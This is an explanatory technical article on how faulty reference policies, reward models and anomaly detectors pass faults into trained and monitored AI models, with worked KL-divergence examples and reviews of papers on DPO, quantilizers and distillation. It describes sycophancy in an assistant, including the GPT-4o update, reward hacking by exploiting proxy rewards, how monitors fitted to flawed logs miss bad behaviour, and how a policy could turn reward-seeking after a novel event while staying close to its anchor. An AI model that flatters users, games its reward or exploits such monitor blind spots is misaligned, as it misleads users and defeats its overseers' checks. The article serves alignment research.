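# Flawed reference points in AI training and monitoring

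## What a reference point is, and the two ways it can be wrong

In AI training and monitoring, a reference point is the behaviour, data or rule against which a method measures deviation. Developers training a new language model often penalise it for drifting from an older one. Operators often record what a running system usually does and raise an alarm at anything unusual. Developers also collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train a second model on them to score answers that nobody has judged. The older model, the record of usual behaviour and the collected judgements are all reference points. These methods treat closeness to the reference point as a good sign, so they can go wrong when the reference point is faulty.

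Suppose a company's assistant flatters its users. When a user states a mistaken belief, the assistant agrees in 80% of its replies and corrects the mistake in the other 20%. The company then trains a successor. A penalty for departing from the old assistant's behavior keeps the successor close to that flattery. A detector fitted to the old assistant's logs rates flattery as normal, because flattery is common in them, and rates a blunt correction as unusual. If users tend to approve of replies that agree with them, a scoring model fitted to their approval also scores flattery highly.

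Something close to this happened in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). After an update, GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This kind of flattery is called sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied stance even when it conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. OpenAI had added a training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and began rolling it back three days later.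 Users' approval had shaped the training and also helped to decide the launch, so the launch test was poorly suited to detecting any problems that training on approval had caused.

### Distance from a reference policy

A language model gives a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. Seen this way, the model is a policy, written π(y|x): the probability of reply y given prompt x. The reference policy, π₀, is a fixed policy that serves as the anchor. It is often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes high-reward replies more probable. The usual measure of how far the new policy has moved from the anchor is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

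KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

The sum runs over all replies y, and the natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

Let the flattering assistant be the reference policy, with only two possible replies: agree (probability 0.8) or correct (0.2). For a successor that does each half the time, the divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 nats.

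A successor that always agrees is ln(1/0.8), or 0.223 nats, from the reference policy, the same distance as the half-reformed model. One that always corrects the mistake is ln(1/0.2), or 1.609 nats, away, about seven times as far. The formula does not distinguish a change for the better from a change for the worse.

In training, the divergence enters as a penalty. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

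expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β, the penalty strength, sets how much extra reward a given departure must earn. With β at 1, the always-correcting model needs 1.39 more units of reward than the always-agreeing one before it comes out ahead. With β at 0.1 it needs 0.139. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the penalty amounts to docking each reply's reward by β · ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. A reply that is rare under the reference policy therefore becomes expensive as soon as the new policy gives it often. They also read the reference policy as a prior in the statistician's sense, a starting belief that the reward then updates (the best policy under the penalty even has an exact formula of that shape).

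### Scores learned from choices

The reward in that expression usually comes from a reward model, a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters seldom assign scores directly. They see two replies to the same prompt and pick one, which, as Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes, is often easier and more reliable than absolute scoring. The Bradley–Terry rule turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

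P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 1.8 gives about 86%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters pick the flattering reply over the honest one in 70% of comparisons, the best fit scores the flattering reply higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction.

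The rule also loses information, because a choice between two replies does not record how much better the winner was. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an evaluator always values actions of type A at 1. The evaluator values type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its merit in the other 60% and values it at 0. B is worth 4 on average, yet it loses 60% of its comparisons with A, and the Bradley–Terry rule places it about 0.41 below A.

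A learned score of this kind is a proxy reward. The true reward is the goal it stands in for, which nobody can observe directly.

### Distance from normal

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. A common way to measure this is to estimate how probable each observation is under normal conditions and use the negative logarithm of that probability as an anomaly score, so that rare observations score high. The detector flags any observation that scores above a chosen threshold.

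A detector fitted to the flattering assistant's logs gives an agreeing reply an anomaly score of −ln 0.8 = 0.223 and a correction a score of −ln 0.2 = 1.609. These are the same two numbers as before, because the KL divergence of a policy that always gives one reply equals that reply's anomaly score under the reference policy. A flaw in the reference therefore distorts the training penalty and the alarm in the same way.

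Two rates describe how well a detector works. The false alarm rate (or type I error rate) is the share of normal cases that it flags, and the power is the share of bad cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates and never lowers either, so where to set it depends on whether a missed case or a needless investigation is worse. With a threshold of 1, the detector above flags every correction and no flattery. If the company wants to catch flattery, the detector has zero power and a 100% false alarm rate on honest corrections.

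A monitor can learn its reference point from data, or somebody can specify it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tools that examine the records of AI agents, divides detectors into those that learn their criteria from earlier runs and those that test for a specified pattern, such as an agent repeating similar steps without progress. The survey also notes that the same run can satisfy one set of criteria and violate another, which is a reason to ask where any given set came from.

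### Why designers use reference points at all

Designers measure behaviour against an imperfect sample of past behaviour largely because they cannot write down what they want. Bista lists what a helpful answer needs: accuracy, relevance, politeness, brevity in some contexts and detail in others, honesty about uncertainty, and safety. No simple rule turns that list into a number. Monitoring has the same problem. Ruff and colleagues write that the true law of normal behaviour is known in only a few cases, such as certain laws of physics, and that people sometimes set it themselves, as in legislation. In most other cases, designers have to estimate it from data. A catalogue of bad behaviour would be a poor substitute, because anomalies are rare and too varied to model completely.

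The other big reason is that reward models are unreliable on replies unlike those people have judged. People can judge only a tiny fraction of the replies a model might give, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces much of the trouble with reward models to this partial coverage. Outside the judged region, the score is an extrapolation and can be wrong in arbitrary ways. Optimisation makes this worse because it searches for high scores, including those that are high only by mistake. Casper and colleagues warn that the reward model is inaccurate away from its training data, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go". Raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward is called reward hacking. A KL penalty guards against it by reducing the reward for replies that were unlikely under the reference policy, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it.

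An anchor would be of some use even if the reward were perfect. Korbak and colleagues show that if one text scores highest, pure reward maximisation ends with a model that produces only that text. Almost nobody wants a language model that always gives the same output, however good the text is.

These are good reasons for having an anchor, but they are little evidence that a particular anchor is good. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a KL penalty "limits how much damage the proxy can do", but it doesn't fix the proxy. Casper and colleagues describe the reference policy, a base model trained on web text, as a convenient starting point rather than a principled one. The developer has evidence about familiar behaviour, but some of that evidence may show that the behaviour is bad.

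### Where the error enters, and which way it points

A reference point usually has a source, which is the behaviour or data it comes from, and a fit, which is the learned model of that source. Ruff and colleagues use separate symbols for the true distribution of normal behaviour, the distribution that generated the data, and the density that a detector estimates. The source is bad when the first two differ, and the fit is bad when the estimated density differs from the distribution that generated the data.

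The two kinds of error need different fixes. Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences, not a failure of reward modelling. If they are right, a larger reward model trained on more comparisons of the same kind will reproduce the preference for flattery more faithfully. More data and better models help with many errors of fit, but not all. Casper and colleagues note that several reward functions can match the same feedback even with unlimited data.

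An error can also be permissive, treating bad behaviour as normal or likely, or restrictive, treating good behaviour as abnormal or unlikely. For reward models, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) defines the error on a reply as the proxy reward minus the target reward. A positive error on a bad reply is permissive, and a negative error on a good one is restrictive.

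The GPT-4o update is an example of a bad source with a permissive error. The clicks recorded what users approved of, and users sometimes approve of replies that do them no good. Undetected fraud in a file of supposedly legitimate payments, called contamination, similarly makes a fraud detector too permissive.

A source can also be wrong because it is too clean, as *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) describes. Suppose a file contains 1,000 payments, all legitimate. An analyst who suspects hidden fraud deletes the 30 with the highest anomaly scores, then sets the threshold so that 2% of the remaining 970, about 19 payments, lie above it. On the original file, that threshold flags those 19 plus the 30 deleted payments, 49 in total. The false alarm rate is 4.9% instead of the 2% the analyst expected, and the extra alarms fall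 on customers whose payments were merely unusual. This is a restrictive error, and the detector's scoring model did not cause it.

A bad fit can produce a permissive error even when raters always choose the correct answer. If correct answers also tend to sound confident, the reward model may learn to reward confidence instead of correctness, a possibility that Casper and colleagues raise. It would then give a confident falsehood a high score.

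A reference point can also be too restrictive, which happens when a model underestimates how likely the rarer parts of good source data are. Ruff and colleagues use the LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, as an example of an unusual but genuine member of a normal class. A detector fitted to a fair sample of cats that includes LaPerms can still give the breed too little probability and flag it much as it would flag a dog.

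A reference point can be too permissive and too restrictive at once. In the two-reply example, the flattering assistant gives agreement a probability of 80%, which leaves only 20% for correction because probabilities sum to one. In a monitor, restrictive errors are easier to notice because they produce false alarms that somebody has to investigate, while permissive errors produce no alarm. In training, even a restrictive error can go unnoticed, because the better reply stays rare and few users see it.

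## How a KL penalty passes on the reference policy's faults

The optimal policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula, so anyone who knows the reference policy and the reward can calculate how much of the reference policy's fault remains after training and how much a mistaken reward adds to it.

### The best policy under the penalty

The expected reward and the penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π₀), are both averages over the policy's own replies, so the quantity that training maximises is a single sum:

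Σ π(y|x) · { r(x,y) − β · ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] }

Here r(x,y) is the reward for reply y to prompt x. Now define another policy:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for r(x,y) and putting the result into the sum gives

β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β · ln Z(x) is the same for every policy π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum lies exactly at π = π*. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same result as a theorem and calls it the foundation of a family of later training methods.

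The formula multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β), so a reply with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can fail. The developer can aim at the wrong target distribution or approximate the right one badly. A fault in the reference policy makes the target wrong, so a better optimiser only brings the trained policy closer to a faulty π*.

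The formula is easiest to use in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. For any two replies a and b to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

ln[π*(a)/π*(b)] = ln[π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

Compare this with what the same training would have produced from a faultless reference policy and the true reward. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the error:

error in the final log-odds = error in the reference log-odds + (error in the reward gap)/β

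The flattering assistant agrees with a mistaken user 80% of the time. Suppose a faultless reference policy would agree 50% of the time, so the reference error is ln 4, or 1.39, and the reward model overrates flattery by 0.85 relative to an honest correction. The table shows the error in favour of flattery at three penalty strengths.

| Penalty strength β | From the reference policy | From the reward | Total |
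|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 0.085 | 1.5 |

A strong penalty almost eliminates the reward model's mistake, as developers intend, but the reference policy's mistake passes into the resulting policy in full at every value of β. A strong penalty also makes that mistake harder to outweigh, because it divides the whole reward by β, including the correct part.

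If two replies to a prompt earn the same reward, the policy that maximises the penalised reward, π*, produces them in the same proportion as the reference policy, however weak the penalty. Any fault that the reward model does not score therefore survives, unless it correlates with something that the reward model does score. Real training usually starts at the reference policy and stops before it reaches π*, which tends to preserve even more of the old behaviour.

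### A biased reference policy and a correct reward

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which the reward contains no error. A base policy answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and the developer trains on exactly those values with β set to 1.

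The reference odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the left-leaning reply. A reward gap of 1 divides them by e, or 2.72, which leaves odds of about 3.3 to 1. The trained policy therefore still gives the left-leaning reply 77% of the time, although the user prefers the other reply and the reward model's scores reflect that preference perfectly. The user's average utility is 1.23 out of a possible 2.

To lower the biased reply's probability to 50%, the reward gap must cancel the reference log-odds, which takes a gap of β · ln 9, or about 2.2β. Lowering it to 1% takes a gap of β · ln(9 × 99), or about 6.8β, because the gap must also produce odds of 99 to 1 against the biased reply. With the user's true gap of 1, the developer would have to lower β to about 0.46 to reach 50% and to about 0.15 to reach 1%.

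The developer can instead exaggerate the reward gap. If the developer scores the left-leaning reply at 0 and the neutral one at 3, the biased reply falls to 31% and the user's average utility rises to 1.69. In the error formula, this deliberate error in the reward gap partly cancels the error in the reference policy.

Exaggerating the reward has the same risks as weakening the penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that multiplying every reward by a constant c, with β fixed, has the same effect as dividing β by c. Tripling the gap from 1 to 3 is therefore the same as cutting β to a third, and it also triples the influence of any mistake in the reward model. The exaggerated reward moves the policy about 1.0 nats from the base policy, compared with 0.07 for the honest reward. Wang and colleagues warn that an unlimited reward for the neutral reply would increase the divergence until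 reward hacking set in.

### Shaping the reward to offset the reference policy

Wang and colleagues then look for the best exaggeration. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and anticipates the other's response. The developer first chooses any reward between 0 and a ceiling B, and the model responds with the policy π* that this reward produces. The developer wants to maximize the user's true utility, but the reward used in training need not equal that utility.

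They prove that the best choice is a threshold reward, which gives the full B to every reply whose true utility lies above a threshold and 0 to every reply below it. The threshold for each prompt equals the average utility of the resulting policy.

The proof depends on a derivative. Raising the reward of reply y changes the user's average utility at the rate

(1/β) · π(y|x) · [utility of y − average utility]

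This is positive exactly when y's utility is above the current average. The developer should therefore give every reply above the average the maximum reward, B, and every reply below it zero. In the political example, with B = 3, the average utility is 1.69, so the neutral reply, with a utility of 2, gets a reward of 3, and the left-leaning reply, with a utility of 1, gets 0. The exaggerated reward in the example was already the best one for that maximum.

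The ceiling also limits how much shaping can achieve. With rewards between 0 and B, training can multiply a reply's probability by at most exp(B/β), which is about 20 for B = 3 and β = 1. Reducing the 90% reply to 1% would require a ceiling of at least 6.8β. Replies above the threshold all get the same reward, so they keep the same proportions relative to one another as in the reference policy.

To use the theorem, Wang and colleagues estimated each prompt's threshold from samples of the base model's output. They then replaced the sharp step with a smooth curve, because small errors near a sharp threshold flip the reward from 0 to B. They tested the method on Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, using two public collections of human preferences. They used the reward to steer the model's choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word),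 without retraining the model. A public reward model stood in for the user's true utility.

One of the steering methods, ARGS, adds the reward to the base model's log-probability for each candidate token. Shaping the reward raised ARGS's average score in all four combinations of model and dataset, from 3.23 to 3.33, 3.26 to 3.40, 1.87 to 2.04 and 2.97 to 3.29. Across ARGS and a second steering method, controlled decoding, GPT-4 rated outputs from shaped rewards as good as or better than those from unshaped ones in 67% of cases on average. That figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%. Shaping improved controlled decoding on Qwen, but on Llama the method failed even before shaping.

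In another test relevant to the formula, Wang and colleagues doubled the number of candidate tokens from 10 to 20. The score for ordinary ARGS fell slightly, from 3.23 to 3.20, while the score for the shaped version rose from 3.33 to 3.40. They suggest that the extra candidates have such low probability under the base model that the amplified reward can make up the difference but the ordinary reward cannot.

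As they increased the weight on an uncapped reward, the reward model's scores rose, but GPT-4 rated the outputs at least as good as the base model's in fewer than 40% of comparisons. This reward hacking did not occur with a tight cap on the reward for each token.

These experiments are good evidence that shaping raises the scores a reward model gives, and the gains held up under a different reward model. They are weaker evidence about inherited bias, because none of them started with a model whose bias was known and measured how much of it remained. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the user's true utility. A developer who has only a learned reward will sometimes put a bad reply above the threshold, and the method then gives that reply the maximum reward.

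### How cheaply training can enlarge a rare fault

Testing may never reveal a fault that the reference policy shows once in a thousand replies, though one that it shows 90% of the time is easy to notice. The KL penalty also does little to stop the rare fault from becoming more common during training.

Suppose the reference policy shows the fault with probability p and the trained policy shows it with probability s. The cheapest way to make that change is to leave everything else in its old proportions, and the divergence is then

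s · ln(s/p) + (1 − s) · ln[(1 − s)/(1 − p)]

For p = 0.001 and s = 0.5 this comes to 3.11 − 0.35, or about 2.8 nats. For s = 1 it is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

| Fault's frequency under the reference policy | Divergence if it appears half the time | Divergence if it always appears | Reward gap that makes it appear half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 nats | 2.3 nats | 2.2β |
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 nats | 4.6 nats | 4.6β |
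| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 nats | 6.9 nats | 6.9β |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats | 13.8β |

The KL divergence needed to make a fault universal grows with the logarithm of the fault's rarity under the reference policy. If the fault is a thousand times rarer, the divergence is only 6.9 nats larger.

These amounts are small for a long reply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations usually spread the penalty over the reply's tokens and add the reward model's score at the end. Over 200 tokens, 6.9 nats averages about 0.035 nats per token.

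Even a modest reward error can cause such a change. If β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates flattery by 0.85, the log-odds of flattery rise by 8.5. A kind of flattery that appeared in 1 in 1,000 of the reference policy's replies would then appear in 83% of replies, because its log-odds would rise from −6.9 to about +1.6. With β at 1, the same error would raise its frequency only to about 1 in 430. The penalty can therefore keep a rare fault rare only if β is large compared with the reward model's errors, but a β that large also preserves the common faults.

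### Quantilizers limit every action separately

A KL penalty limits the average departure from the reference policy, which is why one rare reply can account for so much of the permitted departure. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter kind of limit, the "quantilizer". MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it ranks possible actions by the proxy reward and then picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer imitating a person would choose at random among the best-scoring 10% of the things that person might do.

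The guarantee holds because the quantilizer takes each action in the top fraction 1/q times as often as the reference policy does and never takes the others, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Each action may have a hidden cost, zero or more, that the proxy reward omits. The expected hidden cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, so it can also rise by a factor of at most 1/q. It is at most 10 times the reference policy's expected cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected proxy reward.

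A q-quantilizer lies ln(1/q) nats from its reference policy, which is 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. If the reference policy shows a disastrous fault once in 1,000 actions, this quantilizer shows it at most once in 100. A policy limited only to an average of 2.3 nats could show it in 43% of actions. A quantilizer could show the fault in every action only if q fell to 0.001, which puts it 6.9 nats from the reference policy, the same distance as in the table.

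The guarantee is relative to the reference policy, so it is weak when that policy is bad. The flattering assistant already flatters in 80% of replies, so a limit of ten times that rate rules nothing out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes the condition explicit. The designer may leave a requirement out of the proxy reward only if the demonstrations' average hidden cost, the cost of violating that requirement, is at most some number k. If the omitted part of the reward can only reduce performance, a q-quantilizer's true performance is then at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. If the omitted part has a limited downside but an unlimited upside, either plain imitation or plain optimisation gives a better guarantee.

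Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to stay up and move ahead, but it earned proxy reward for leaning forward. A reinforcement learning agent learned to lean and fall over. In all three tasks, quantilizers trained on human demonstrations beat the agents that maximised the proxy reward. The 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the same demonstrations at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that a real quantilizer can fall short of the theory because it sees only a sample of demonstrations and learns an approximation of the top fraction.

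Repetition also weakens the limit. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of five steps, with q at 0.1, can make each action 10 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and so can make a particular sequence of five actions 100,000 times as likely.

### Good behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows

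The same calculation applies when the rare behaviour is good. A desirable reply that the reference policy gives once in a million times needs a reward advantage of 13.8β to appear half the time. The model also has to produce the reply during training before reinforcement learning can reward it. In 100,000 replies, there is only about a 10% chance that a one-in-a-million reply will appear at least once.

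Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, call these two obstacles the learning trap and the sampling trap. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation, and then train the small model on people's preferences, using the distilled model as the reference policy. Distillation tends to preserve common behaviour and lose rare behaviour. Cha and Cho argue that developers should instead train the larger model on preferences before distilling it.

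Cha and Cho's simplest experiment uses points on a plane instead of text. The true distribution has eight clusters, and training aims to concentrate on one chosen cluster. A larger model with six components learns from the true distribution, and a smaller model with four or three components learns from the larger one. Cha and Cho measure recall, the average log-probability that a model gives to points from the true distribution, and precision, which is how plausible the model's own points are under the true distribution. In their illustration, the two models have almost identical precision, at −2.27, but recall is −2.01 for the larger model and −2.96 for the four-component model, because the smaller model has lost whole clusters.

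Because of that difference, the larger model generated more than twice as many points with near-maximum reward at the start of training as the three-component model did. Cha and Cho then trained with two reinforcement learning algorithms and with direct preference optimization, running each setting 20 times. Preference training before distillation gave higher reward and better concentration on the target in nearly all settings, usually with less variation between runs. Longer training did not close the gap for models distilled first. With β at 1 or more, these models sometimes covered the whole distribution better, but they did so by spreading probability widely and missed the target cluster.

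Cha and Cho repeated the comparison with small language models from the SmolLM2 family. A model with 1.7 billion parameters served as the true distribution, one with 360 million as the broad reference policy, and one with 135 million as the distilled reference policy. With β at 0.7 and three runs per method, aligning first again produced higher reward and closer agreement with the target. Under direct preference optimization, the distill-first model had marginally better recall.

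The formula makes this result plausible. Rewards in the language-model test could not exceed about 8.5. At β = 0.7, a behaviour that the reference policy shows once in a million times needs a reward advantage of 9.7 to make up half of the trained policy's outputs, so it would remain less common than that even with the maximum reward.

However, the experiments do not isolate the reference policy as the cause. In the align-first order, the model that undergoes preference training is larger as well as broader, and its size alone may help it learn the target better. In the language-model test, the target was a model distilled from the 360-million-parameter reference policy, which favours the align-first order. Cha and Cho acknowledge that their models are small, that the reward had no noise and that every text began with the same prompt, "The". Their results support keeping rare good behaviour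 in the reference policy, but they do not show how much of that behaviour developers lose in large commercial models.

### Direct preference optimization when the reference policy ranks a pair wrongly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of replies without building a separate reward model, but the reference policy remains in its formula. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, set out the derivation. Rearranging the formula for π* expresses the reward in terms of the two policies:

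r(x,y) = β · ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β · ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry rule uses only the gap between two rewards, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Write Δ for the trained policy's margin, the log-probability of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected reply, and Δ₀ for the same margin under the reference policy. The loss for one pair is then

−ln σ(β · (Δ − Δ₀))

Training lowers this loss by making Δ − Δ₀ larger. It therefore rewards improvement over the reference policy, whether or not the preferred reply has become the more likely one. But when someone uses the model, Δ alone determines which of the two replies is more likely.

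*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs for which Δ₀ is negative, meaning that the reference policy gives the rejected reply a higher probability than the chosen one. The strength of the training signal from a pair is proportional to the weight σ(−β · (Δ − Δ₀)). This weight is one half for every pair at the start, when the trained policy equals the reference policy, and it falls as the trained policy improves on the reference policy.

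In Yuan and colleagues' example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the current margin is −1. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, giving the rejected reply e (about 2.72) times the probability of the preferred one. But its margin is 2 higher than the reference policy's, so the weight has dropped to σ(−2), or about 0.119. They call this premature satisfaction.

If people's labels are mixed, DPO can even end up with the wrong ranking. Suppose 70% of people prefer the better reply. The loss is lowest when β · (Δ − Δ₀) equals ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With Δ₀ at −3 and β at 1, the final margin Δ is −2.15, so the better reply gets about 10% of the two replies' combined probability. As in the error formula, the reference policy's mistake carries over in full.

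A better reference policy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yuan and colleagues tested three reference policies built on Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 preference pairs. Even the strongest of the three, which had already had preference training, ranked about 45% of the pairs against the label. Some of those cases may reflect length more than quality, because the ranking uses the sum of log-probabilities over the whole reply, which tends to be lower for longer replies.

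Their correction, called HyPO, replaces Δ₀ in the loss with the larger of Δ₀ and zero. This leaves the loss unchanged when the reference policy agrees with the label and treats the reference policy as neutral when it disagrees. In the example above, the weight becomes σ(1), or 0.731, about six times the DPO value. It stays above one half until the policy ranks the pair correctly.

The most controlled test changed only this term and kept the starting model, Llama-3-8B, and the other settings the same. HyPO raised the share of evaluation pairs that the trained model ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. It also raised the length-adjusted win rate from 24.3% to 28.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model.

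The paper's headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across four base models and two tests, comes from a version of HyPO that also used a stronger reference policy and an added margin that makes every pair harder to satisfy. On the same Llama model, that version scored 34.7%, which is 10.4 points above DPO. The change to Δ₀ alone accounts for 4.5 of those points. SimPO, which uses no reference policy, scored 30.7% with its own tuned settings, higher than HyPO with only the change to Δ₀.

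The size of the effect depends on β. The example uses β = 1, but the controlled test used 0.01. With that value and margins of −3 and −1, the DPO weight would be 0.495, almost the same as at the start. Premature satisfaction would then matter only for pairs whose margins are many tens of nats. Such margins are possible, because a reply's log-probability is a sum over hundreds of tokens, but the worked example may overstate how common the problem is.

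HyPO also relies on correct labels. When the reference policy disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO could then amplify the noise more than DPO does. HyPO also offers no protection when the label and the reference policy share a fault. If the old assistant flatters and the raters like flattery, Δ₀ is positive for a pair where they preferred the flattering reply, so HyPO's loss is the same as DPO's.

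Ferrara and colleagues studied bias that comes from the labels. They signed the UltraFeedback replies with first names that signal a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour certain names. After DPO, a model that had used the names evenly had a 96% probability of using a favoured one. Their corrected method, BA-DPO, adds a parameter for each annotator's bias and estimates it during training. BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of the shift.

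Once the annotators' bias is removed, the trained model keeps whatever rate the reference policy had. That worked well here because the reference policy was balanced. A reference policy that used one kind of name 90% of the time would have passed on roughly that rate. Ferrara and colleagues prove that more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish a feature that makes replies better from a bias that every annotator shares, because both produce identical votes. Their method lets the developer set a target rate instead, such as one half, and they describe the choice between that target and the reference policy's rate as a normative decision.

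## When the reference policy is a learned imitation

A developer who distrusts the old assistant could base the reference policy on a better source, such as a group of careful human experts. But the KL formula requires a probability for every possible action, and nobody can get those probabilities directly from a person. The developer has to record what the experts do, train a model to imitate them, and penalise departures from that model. Since the experts are a sound source, any fault in the reference policy comes from errors in the model's imitation of them.

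An imitation can make a permissive error by leaving some probability on actions the experts would never take. It can also make a restrictive error in situations the experts never faced, by putting far too much probability on a poor guess and almost none on any better action. Researchers have studied the two errors separately, and the remedies have opposite effects.

### Close to the imitation, far from the expert

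Fitting an imitation π₀ to the recorded behaviour of an expert with policy τ makes KL(τ ‖ π₀) small. The penalty keeps KL(π ‖ π₀) small, where π is the policy in training. The developer wants KL(π ‖ τ) to be small, but *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a coin example to show that keeping the other two divergences small does not guarantee this.

Suppose the expert τ never tosses heads, but the imitation π₀, fitted to a finite run of tails, gives heads a probability of 0.5%. The imitation appears excellent, since KL(τ ‖ π₀) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats. If the trained policy π copies the imitation exactly, the penalty is zero, but KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite because π sometimes tosses heads and the expert never does. Over 1,000 tosses, π has a 99% chance of producing at least one head.

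Ordinary distances cannot behave like this. If a shop is within a kilometre of a station and the station is within a kilometre of a school, the shop is within two kilometres of the school. Mathematicians call this rule the triangle inequality, and KL divergence does not obey it. A little algebra gives the relation that holds instead:

KL(π ‖ τ) = KL(π ‖ π₀) + Σ π(y) · ln[π₀(y)/τ(y)]

The last sum is the imitation's error averaged over what the trained policy does. Fitting the imitation controls only the error averaged over what the expert does. Giving 0.5% probability to an act that the expert never performs raises the imitation's training loss by just 0.005 nats. Reinforcement learning can then make that act common if it earns more reward.

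### A cheap switch after something new

A finite record of someone's behaviour can't rule out every alternative. Someone who has watched a driver for a year in dry weather has little evidence about what the driver does in snow, so a reasonable forecast has to spread its probability over several possibilities. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about how much this uncertainty leaves open, using an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction.

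Solomonoff induction makes predictions using every computer program that could have produced the record. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs that predict the record badly lose weight as the data comes in. The imitator's forecast of the expert's next action is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts.

Now let an event happen for the first time. The theorem says that some policy earns almost the highest attainable reward from then on, while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays under a fixed limit. The proof goes like this:

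1. Take any program that predicts the expert. Add an instruction to it: once the event has happened, choose the actions that earn the most reward. The longer program is also a possible explanation of the record. If the addition takes Δ bits, its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
2. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. When the event first occurs, the ratio between their weights has not changed.
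3. Every program has a twin of this kind. Together the twins hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
4. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two never exceeds Δ · ln 2, and so neither does the KL divergence, in nats.

(The published statement divides by ln 2 where this argument multiplies by it. That gives a looser limit, which also holds.)

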